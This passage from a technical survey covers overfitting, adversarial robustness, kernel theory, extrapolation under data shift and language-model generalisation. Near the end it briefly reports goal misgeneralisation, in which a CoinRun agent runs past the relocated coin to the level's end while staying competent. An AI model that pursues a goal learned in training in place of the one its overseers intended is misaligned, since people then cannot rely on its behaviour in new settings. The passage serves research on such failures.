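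For another target, with r = 0.1, Peng and Yang increased the number of training points from 80 to 300. The risk of the unconstrained local polynomial fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the singular-kernel estimator's risk rose from 1.233 to 2.246. The theory predicts this rise closely. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.1 in either direction can reach a twentieth of the interval, which contains about 4 of 80 training points or 15 of 300. The expected largest squared noise value is about 1.2 among 4 points and 2.2 among 15.

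Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars, using 300 of them for training. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the ordinary test error rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial error at r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042.

With all seven inputs, the adversarial error rose less, as the theory predicts. If the cars were evenly spread, an attacker who could change each input by 0.1 would reach about 12 training cars with two inputs, but only 0.004 with seven. Heavy cars tend to have powerful engines, so real cars are not evenly spread and the second figure is too low. Still, it suggests that noisy training points within reach are not the only reason longer training reduces robustness.

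### Stopping training early

Training fits most of the noise last, so stopping early can avoid fitting it. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves this for very wide ReLU networks in the kernel regime. Stopping at time t has roughly the same effect as ridge regression with λ proportional to 1/t. If training stops at a time proportional to n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the network reaches the best possible adversarial rate with only ordinary training on unaltered data.

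The theorem assumes that s is greater than d/2, so a target with ten inputs needs more than five derivatives in the Sobolev sense. Under that assumption the ordinary error falls faster than n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The assumption itself removes most of the curse of dimensionality, so the result has little bearing on rough targets with many inputs.

If training continues to an exact fit, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(n r^d), provided n r^d grows without limit. The same bound already holds at any time after n^(1+6/d). The proof relies on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is proportional to the distance between the two closest training points. The smaller this eigenvalue is, the longer the network takes to fit the last part of the noise. Ignoring constants, for n = 10,000, d = 10 and s = 5.5, the good stopping time is around 125 and the bound applies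 from around 2.5 million. The theorems do not cover the times in between.

The paper's experiments calculate the predictions of infinitely wide networks directly from the kernel formula. They use a sine wave with one input, an artificial target with five, and diabetes progression data with ten. In all three, the adversarial risk falls and then rises during training, forming a U-shaped curve. The rise is steep with one input, while with more inputs the risk levels off well above its minimum. A finite network with 100,000 hidden neurons and ten training points also produced a U-shaped curve. The function it learned was smooth when training was stopped early, but had sharp peaks at the noisy training points by the end of training.

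These curves agree with the theorem but are weak evidence for its mechanism in higher dimensions. The largest attack had r = 0.05. With five input variables and 400 evenly spread training points, an attack of this size would reach fewer than 0.001 training points on average. The risk also rises at r = 0, where there is no attack, so ordinary overfitting must account for much of the increase.

The paper also tries to repair the overfitted model by smoothing it. For each query, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input many times, discards the most extreme predictions and averages the rest. This kept the risk stable on the sine wave even after a million training steps, but worked poorly on the five-input target and the diabetes data. One likely reason is that these had too few training points to average over. With 400 points, a window reaching 0.1 in each direction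 contains about 80 points on average when there is one input, but only 0.13 when there are five.

### Spiky kernels

With ordinary kernels, fitting noisy labels exactly is harmful even without an attacker. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the dimension is fixed, the error of such a fit on unperturbed inputs stays above a positive constant no matter how large the training set is. The result covers many common kernels, including the tangent kernels of ReLU networks. With n training points, each noisy label pulls the function away from the target over a region of volume about 1/n, so together these regions fill a fixed share of the space.

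The way around this is to make the regions much smaller. Haas and colleagues add a narrow spike to a smooth kernel:

k(x, x') = k_smooth(x, x') + ρ k_spike(x, x')

The spike is a local kernel whose bandwidth is far smaller than the spacing between training points, which Haas and colleagues put at about n^(−1/d) in slides on the same work. Each training point is then similar to itself under k_spike and to almost nothing else, so the spike's kernel matrix is close to the identity matrix I. The coefficients of the exact fit become

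α ≈ (K_smooth + ρI)⁻¹ y

These are the coefficients of ridge regression with λ = ρ. Away from the training points, the spikes contribute almost nothing, so the model predicts nearly the same values as ridge regression with the smooth kernel. At each training point, the spike adds the difference between the smooth part's prediction and the noisy label. With a suitable choice of ρ and bandwidth, the ordinary error goes to zero as n grows.

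Neural networks can also fit noisy data exactly and still predict well if a small, rapidly oscillating sine is added to the ReLU. Haas and colleagues trained such a network on 15 noisy points on a circle, and it fitted them exactly while predicting almost as well as possible elsewhere. An ordinary ReLU network fitted the same points with too smooth a curve and predicted poorly.

An attacker can find the spikes that ordinary queries miss. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* studies a kernel of this type with spikes of width n^(−3/d), and proves that its adversarial risk also grows at least like log(n r^d) after enough training. With one input and 100 training points, each spike is about one millionth wide, and together they cover roughly 0.02% of the interval. A random query almost never lands on a spike, but an attacker who can move by 0.01 usually has one or two within reach.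 This model is accurate on average but fragile under attack, the combination that the curse of dimensionality could not explain.

### How many training points an attacker can reach

The risk grows with log(n r^d) only when many training points fall inside the attacker's ball, which rarely happens with high-dimensional data. With r = 0.1 and d = 10, r^d is 10^−10, so log(n r^d) is negative until n passes 10^10. The bound becomes substantial only with far more examples than that. For CIFAR-10, with r = 8/255 and d = 3,072, n would have to exceed 10^4618 for the logarithm to be positive.

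Even if photographs varied in only 20 directions, n would still have to be around 10^22, far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. This estimate takes the distance of 22.6 between two noise images as a rough scale for the data, so an attack of length 1.74 covers 0.077 of that scale. Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can give optimal robustness to a network that nearly fits noisy labels. That holds when the data are dense enough for the attack size, but at the usual attack size on CIFAR-10, the unavoidable loss of robustness from an exact fit is close to zero.

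Classification has the same problem. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) assumes that a fraction η of the training labels are flipped at random and that a classifier fits every label, including the flipped ones. Let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover the data. With about (8N/η) log N training examples, an attacker can make the classifier err on at least a quarter of all queries, because most queries have a mislabelled training point nearby. For MNIST at r = 0.2, the theorem requires at least 10^784 examples.

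Better proofs cannot reduce this number without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data on a high-dimensional sphere where some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples exactly and is still robust to small attacks. For d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. The classifier gives each mislabelled point its own tiny region, and the points are so far apart that an attacker can rarely reach them.

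### Label noise in trained networks

Real networks become fragile with far less noisy data than these theorems require. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on MNIST with some labels randomly changed. As the share of random labels increased, the error under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that for their theorem to explain similar measurements on CIFAR-10, the images would have to vary in fewer than two dimensions.

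In a smaller experiment, Sanyal and colleagues took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding Gaussian noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. In the network's last internal layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points whose label matched the network's wrong prediction. Far fewer adversarial examples existed early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. So an attacker may be able to bring a query close to a mislabelled training point in the network's internal representation, even when no such point is within reach in pixel space.

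Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the explanation also needs inductive bias, the kind of function a training method prefers among those that fit the data. In their illustration, the data lie on a line in a plane. To fit a mislabelled point, the classifier gives the wrong label to a T-shaped region whose narrow stem meets the line at that point and whose wide bar lies just above the line. The classifier still labels the other points beneath the bar correctly, but a small upward push moves them into the T. One mislabelled point can therefore make the classifier fragile at many inputs far from it. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that in networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed for fragility grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons.

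Randomly flipped labels also do more harm than real labelling errors. Paleka and Sanyal trained a 34-layer network to fit human annotators' CIFAR-10 labels exactly, though about 9% of them were wrong. The network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, and more robust than one trained with the same rate of random errors. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few ordinary images around them.

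Adversarial training leaves some noisy labels unfitted, which may be part of why it works. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network reproduced every training label, while an adversarially trained one failed to reproduce 997, of which 994 were random. The adversarially trained network still fitted most of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training lowered accuracy on the training images, from 99.98% to 86.03% with L2 attacks of size 1. The unfitted images included rare but correctly labelled ones, which helps explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on new, unperturbed images.

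Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they also report that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. A modest share of wrong labels, mostly on unusual images, seems too small to explain why attacks on the conventionally trained WideResNet succeed on essentially every photograph.

### Exact fits without noise

An exact fit can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with more input dimensions than training examples. The noiseless labels are θ* · x for an unknown vector θ*. The attacker may move a query only at right angles to θ*, so the correct answer never changes.

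Many vectors fit such data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. When there are twice as many input dimensions as examples and the data is evenly spread, this vector is the sum of half of θ* and a perpendicular component as long as that half. The perpendicular component is error, and an attacker can exploit it by moving the query in its direction.

Ridge regression shrinks both the component along the true signal and the component at right angles to it. For ordinary queries, the loss of true signal outweighs the benefit, so the best λ is zero. Under a strong enough attack, the component at right angles adds more to the risk, and some positive λ gives a lower risk. Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarially trained linear classifiers. Small networks trained to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST images, with doubtful examples removed, were also more robust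 when training stopped early.

In one experiment, adding wrong labels even made an unregularised linear classifier more robust. With enough wrong labels, the classifier could no longer fit all the data under attack, so it didn't reach the fragile exact solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better.

Results for linear models are mixed. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in linear models with more parameters than examples, the exact fit with the smallest weight norm is always vulnerable in the benign setting, even if the true function is robust. They also show that under suitable conditions, no single ridge penalty keeps both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained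 linear classifiers can achieve nearly optimal values of both risks despite fitting noisy labels, if the attacks are moderate. When the data are sparse, a model's robustness therefore depends partly on which exact fit is chosen.

### The law of robustness

A different line of work asks how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data without becoming steep. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise,

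L ≥ √(nd/p)

Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and typical inputs have length about 1. For Gaussian data and many other distributions in high dimension d, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by more than about L/√d, a property called isoperimetry. The probability that one fixed function fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L².

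With p = n, which is barely enough to fit the data, L has to be about √d. This means that at some point, a step 1/√d times the length of a typical input can change the output by about 1, as in random networks. To keep L constant, the model needs about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke put the effective dimension of MNIST between 15 and 150, which gives 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In experiments by Madry and co-workers, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, the same reasoning gives 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 10^8 to 10^9.

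Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative". The effective dimension is uncertain, the experiments limited the L∞ norm of attacks while the theorem uses the L2 norm, and the noise level of MNIST has no clear meaning. They also point out that the law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level, so early stopping can avoid it.

The law also concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the function's steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may occur far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data exactly and still be almost flat on average, with an exponentially small mean squared gradient. Peng and Yang therefore treat the Lipschitz constant as only a proxy for robustness.

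The later paper *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, drops the isoperimetry assumption. For bounded data, the bound then loses its factor of d and becomes √(n/p), which no longer implies that a smooth fit needs many more parameters than examples. A second bound, n^(1/d), does not depend on p, but for CIFAR-10 it is only about 1.004.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovers the original bound for some data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, as long as p, including logarithmic factors, is at most about 61n. For larger models the proven bound is weaker, and Peter shows that some weakening is unavoidable for some data. Peter also cites Shmalo's July 2026 proof of the original law, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer.

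Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter reports a 2023 finding by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stay fragile at any size, while some tangent-kernel models become robust once p reaches about nd. Both are kernel methods, so the difference must come from the kernel.

Bubeck and Sellke use a local kernel machine to show that their bound is nearly the best possible. If all training points are at least a distance of 1 apart, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere usually are, the function

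f(x) = Σ_i g(‖x − x_i‖) y_i

fits every label exactly, where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance 1. It needs only n(d + 1) parameters to store the data, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. But it returns zero for any query at least 1 away from every training point, which on such data includes nearly all new queries. This kernel machine has no steep slopes for an attacker to exploit, and it predicts almost nothing.

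## What networks do under larger shifts in the data

Under some larger shifts in the data, some trained networks' outputs move roughly towards a default value. Other networks give larger and more confident outputs the further a query moves from the training data. Bubeck and Sellke's kernel machine returns zero for any query far from its training points, so it matches only the first behaviour.

### Moving a query away from the data

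In the earlier example, the training points were 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, 3 and 2. The table shows what two kernels predict as the query moves to the right. Both fit the training labels exactly. The first is the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, and the second is the tangent kernel of a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network also gets a constant second input of 1, because without it the kernel could only fit a straight line through the origin here.

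| Query | Gaussian kernel | ReLU tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 0 | 12.66 |

Far from the data, the Gaussian prediction approaches zero, while the ReLU prediction approaches a straight line with a slope of about 0.11. The ReLU prediction keeps growing because its kernel's scores grow with the query's length. The scores also depend on angles, but these barely change at that distance.

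Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this happens with any number of inputs for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output comes within ε of a constant once the distance is of order 1/ε. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, so the networks became almost linear as soon as the inputs left that range.

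Whether such a network fails far from its training data therefore depends on the target function. Xu and colleagues' networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They did well on linear targets and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin. A two-layer network with a squaring function in place of the ReLU extrapolated a quadratic target, but a four-layer version failed because it computes polynomials of higher degree.

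Even for a linear target, the training data have to cover every direction from the origin. If they do, the network's predictions converge to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows. The errors were much larger when one input coordinate stayed constant during training or when some coordinates were always negative. In theory, if the input has d coordinates, 2d examples are enough when they consist of d vectors at right angles to each other and the negatives of those vectors. With 3,072 coordinates, a network trained on 6,144 such examples is exactly right at any distance. Linear targets are a very easy case, but the result shows that neither distance nor high dimension is enough to make a network fail.

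### Confidence far from the data

A classifier's confidence is the highest class probability its softmax function produces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for trained ReLU networks of any width or depth, this confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

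A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear plus a constant in each. A ray can't return to a convex region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region. From there on, each class's output has a constant slope along the ray. The output with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the probability of its class approaches 1. The only exceptions are regions where two classes have exactly the same slopes, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

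Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite for Gaussian kernel classifiers. With C classes, every probability is within ε of 1/C if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ σ² log(A / log(1 + Cε))

Here A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. For ten classes and ε = 0.01, a query 2.2 bandwidths away is far enough if A = 10, and four bandwidths are enough even if A is a million. Such a kernel machine therefore becomes maximally uncertain a short distance from its data.

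Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a ReLU network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. But after they moved the values back into range, the conventionally trained networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

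Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They compared networks' outputs with the best constant answer, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training labels, which is 10% per class on CIFAR-10. For regression with squared error, it is the average label.

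They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, including corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other users. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new data from the training data. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a new example is new, which is 0.5 if it cannot distinguish the two sets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved towards the best constant answer. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Some networks also predicted a standard deviation, which increased with the shift, so the drift is not just a general shrinking of outputs.

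The evidence from the product reviews is weaker. Kang and colleagues amplified the shift in the reviews by keeping only those that a network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could produce some of the drift.

Their explanation is that a trained network's weight matrices respond strongly only along a few directions, where the features of training images mostly lie. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the layers' constant terms end up determining most of the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, these terms alone gave nearly the best constant answer.

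The two findings can both be true of one network because the studies change the input in different ways. Hein and colleagues increase the length of the input vector, while Kang and colleagues mostly change what the input shows. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the output is the input's length times a factor that depends only on its direction. A sketch may reduce that factor to a tenth, but multiplying all the pixel values by ten would restore the output to its usual size. Kang and colleagues' theorem about shrinking features excludes this case by limiting the length of inputs to 1. Layer normalisation also prevents unlimited growth, because it rescales a layer's activations to a fixed size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) reports that a single such layer is enough.

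Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary images partly fit the drift. Their CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 94.9% on its test photographs, 80.0% on house numbers and 73.8% on pictures of classrooms, all still far above the 10% of a uniform prediction. On smoothed noise, which looks nothing like a photograph, it averaged 82.5%, higher than on the classrooms. So confidence does not fall steadily with distance from the training data, even for valid images.

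An attacker can reverse the drift toward a constant answer. When Hein and colleagues searched near the noise images for inputs that raised confidence, average confidence rose to 100%. Kang and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method moved an MNIST classifier's outputs away from the best constant answer and made its features larger, even though the altered digits were further from the training data according to their score. Attacks and natural shifts can therefore have opposite effects inside a network, so it is hard to explain both by distance from the training data alone.

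Hein and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by also training the network to give low confidence on noise images and the most misleading inputs near them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence to 10.0% on noise and 11.2% on inputs found by searching for high confidence, without increasing ordinary test error. But confidence stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, so the training did not lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs in general.

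Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a loss for which the best constant prediction is also a safe one. In their example, a network predicts the reward for each action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is a reward of −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As the shift grew, the network abstained more often. A standard classifier never abstained, because its training did not reward abstaining.

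### A formula for kernel regression under shift

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) calculated the average error of kernel regression under a shift in the data, for any kernel, any target and any pair of training and query distributions.

They split the kernel into patterns φ_ρ, which are functions of the input with eigenvalues η_ρ. Under the training distribution, each pattern has a mean square of 1 and no two patterns are correlated. The target is a sum Σ a_ρ φ_ρ. With n training examples, the average fitted function contains the fraction nη_ρ/(nη_ρ + κ) of pattern ρ, so the part still missing is

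r_ρ = κ a_ρ / (nη_ρ + κ)

The number κ acts as the effective ridge penalty and solves κ = λ + κ Σ_ρ η_ρ/(nη_ρ + κ). It can be positive even if λ is zero, because a finite number of examples cannot determine every pattern. The expected squared error on the queries is then

error = Σ_ρ Σ_τ r_ρ r_τ O_ρτ + V, with O_ρτ = E[φ_ρ(x) φ_τ(x)]

where the expectation in O is over queries x. V is the variance from the random choice of training examples and their label noise.

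The overlap matrix O is the only part of the formula that depends on the query distribution. If queries come from the training distribution, O is the identity matrix. A diagonal entry above 1 means a pattern is larger on the queries than it was in training, which magnifies any error in learning it. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means two patterns that were uncorrelated in training vary together on the queries, so their errors can add up or cancel. V also depends on the diagonal entries, because variance matters more where the patterns are large.

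Suppose the kernel has missed 0.5 of each of two patterns. Without a shift, the double sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If a shift gives the patterns a correlation of 0.8 without changing their sizes, the sum rises to 0.9. With a correlation of −0.8, it falls to 0.1. A mismatch can help if the queries come mostly from places where the remaining errors are small or cancel.

Canatar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They kept the training distribution uniform and used the formula to find which images should appear more often among the queries to lower or raise the error. Both the tangent kernel and real networks with 2,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted curves. The error was lower on the favourable mixture than on queries from the training distribution, and higher on the unfavourable mixture.

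A mismatch in the training data can help too, if examples are scarce. In a linear problem with 120 input dimensions, the target depended on 60 of them, but mostly on 40. With fewer than 60 examples, training on data that varied only in those 40 dimensions worked better. With more examples it worked worse, because the kernel cannot learn how the label depends on a dimension that doesn't vary in training, so the error from the other 20 remained.

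If the training inputs lie on a sphere of radius R, the queries lie on a sphere of radius R', and the kernel is the ReLU tangent kernel, then every diagonal entry of O is (R'/R)². Doubling the queries' radius therefore quadruples the squared error. But this calculation assumes that the target grows in proportion to the input's length, so the target's values also double and the error relative to them stays the same.

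With other kernels, predicting outside the training range can take far more training examples than predicting inside it. For a kernel made of waves and a periodic target, one example per wave was enough to reproduce the target inside the range, but reproducing it outside took about 250 per wave. The kernel could still succeed outside the range because it contained the right waves, like the sine model that Domingos described. Some of those waves were hard to learn because they hardly varied over the short training range.

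The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, although its predictions matched the simulations closely. It applies to networks only in the kernel regime. There, it shows that the kernel still predicts well far from the training points if it has already learned the patterns that matter for those queries, so distance to the nearest training point is the wrong quantity to look at.

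### Does distance predict failure in vision models?

Most tests of data shifts in vision use ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of the same classes. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that were difficult for an earlier network. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (October 2026) still used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet to test a method for predicting a classifier's mistakes.

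As a single type of corruption becomes more severe, distance increases and errors usually do too, but images fail at different levels of severity. *CNS-Bench* (2025) increases a shift continuously and records when a classifier starts to fail on each image, which gives a spread of failure points instead of one accuracy figure per level.

Different corruptions are harder to place on one scale. Kang and colleagues tested networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the best constant answer, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it. They also note that their measure of shift can be high for data the network should handle well. This happens when the new data are one distinctive part of the training data, because a classifier can easily tell that part from the whole.

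When researchers plot many vision models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes using this pattern, called accuracy on the line, to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data. For models trained on the same images, the pixel distance from training data to shifted data is the same, so it cannot explain why some of them do better than others. It could still help explain why the whole line is lower for one test set than for another.

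How often models give the same answers can also help predict their accuracy under a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict accuracy without labels from the new data. For one method based on this agreement, the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images. The method does not measure how far the new images are from the training images.

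*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of distance between test and training images most directly, by removing training images that resemble the test images. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best. It classifies sketches and renditions far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. This may be because its training data come from the web and contain many sketches, which would put the test images close to its training images.

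Networks label sketches more accurately when the training data contains similar images, but similarity may not explain the whole difference. The researchers measured similarity as the cosine between two images' feature vectors in a separate CLIP model. Accuracy was 35% for sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% for sketches with near-copies in the training data. Removing 50 to 150 million training images also reduced accuracy much faster when the most similar ones went first than when the choice was random. But unusual sketches may also be harder to recognise, and removing so many images takes away much besides near neighbours.

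Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore ran a more selective test. They started with about 201 million training images, including ImageNet itself. For each test image, they removed every training image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet image was, so the remaining data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. They then retrained CLIP separately for each test set.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
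|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |

Close neighbours mattered for sketches and renditions, but they explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. CLIP still reached 44.8% on sketches, while the line for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% at the same ordinary accuracy. This gap of about 30 points remained even though both training sets were equally far from the sketches by this measure.

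The selective test still left many drawings in the training data. It might remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image, but keep sketches of cats. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand as natural or as renditions, mainly according to whether the image kept its fine texture, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4%, or about 12 million, of the images left after an earlier round of removal were renditions.

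They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, and its accuracy on renditions dropped significantly. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from having seen them in training. The two studies suggest that a model needs examples of a style, but not necessarily ones close to each test image. This fits the kernel formula, in which a permanent error remains if the training data never varies along a direction, but examples anywhere along that direction can help.

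Distance from the training data gives some indication of how accurate a model will be, but a model can do better on a more distant dataset than on a nearer one. The pathology model described earlier did well at the hospital whose images, by one measure, differed most from the others. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) found something similar for models that look for security flaws in code. Accuracy generally fell with distance from the training data, but one model was right 57.4% of the time on code from a later period, the furthest group, and only 51.7% of the time on code from other projects, which was nearer.

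### Failures that distance does not order

A model can also fail because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose each input has two numbers and the correct label is the first. The training points are (1, 2) with label 1 and (−1, −2) with label −1, so the second number is always twice the first in training.

A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero gives the two input numbers weights of 0.2 and 0.4, so 80% of its output on the training data comes from the second number. It correctly predicts 3 for the query (3, 6), which is about 4.5 away from the nearest training point. For the query (1, −2), which is only 2 away, it predicts −0.6 when the answer is 1. The model fails on the nearer query because that query breaks the training data's relationship between the two numbers, which (3, 6) preserves.

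Xu and colleagues connect shortcuts to their condition that training data cover every direction. If every camel in the training images stands in a desert, the data lack some combinations of features, and a network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel on grass. The age-estimating network may also have learned a shortcut. It predicted higher ages as impulse noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect it was treating uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

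Test data do not reveal a shortcut if they contain the same shortcut as the training data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of fake articles a model finds with the share of articles it labels fake that really are fake. A perfect model scores 1. When the articles were split randomly into training and test sets, a small language model scored 0.999. When the test articles covered topics absent from training, it scored 0.26, but it still scored 0.9999 on held-out articles from the training topics. The model had learned signs of an article's source that stopped being reliable on the new topics.

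Part of that collapse came from a badly placed threshold. With the best threshold for the new topics, the F1 score would have been 0.80, so the model still ranked the articles fairly well. But no one would have chosen that threshold based on the data from the old topics.

Agents that learn by trial and error can fail in a related way called goal misgeneralisation, in which they remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In the best-known example, Langosco and co-workers trained an agent in 2022 to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the training levels. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

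The new levels looked almost the same as the old ones, and the agent's skills carried over. Its behaviour neither became erratic nor faded towards a default, as a Gaussian kernel machine's output would. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward, so training did not favour either goal. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it.

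## Language models: reworded prompts and unfamiliar problems

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each new token is added to the text, so a long answer is a series of predictions, each for a slightly different query point. The training points are passages from the training data, and each passage's label is the token that followed it. Attributing a failure to a prompt's distance from these passages requires a way to measure distance between texts.

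### Distance between texts

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but the smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token, which can reverse the meaning. Word overlap, the simplest measure of similarity between two texts, counts the words they share. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" share four of their five distinct words but have opposite meanings, while "The film was good" and "I enjoyed the movie" share only one of seven but mean nearly the same.

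Embedding distance handles synonyms better. A network turns each text into a vector, and the distance or angle between two vectors measures how different the texts are. The result depends on the network used. Embedding distances also failed to rank the two groups of code in the study of security flaws described earlier.

Frequency in the training data is a measure of density, the quantity behind the curse of dimensionality. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and co-workers asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. But the frequency here is that of the answer. The enciphered prompts look like gibberish in both cases, so their distance from ordinary text cannot easily explain the difference.

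Gradient similarity is the tangent kernel applied to texts. Domingos's theorem uses this measure, but computing it requires access to the model's parameters and, for every text, a gradient with one entry per parameter. Researchers have therefore tried kernel descriptions mainly on two smaller problems, fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples

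Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Domingos's formula still applies, with the pretrained model as the starting point, so the constant b(x) is the pretrained model's output and the sum covers only the fine-tuning examples.

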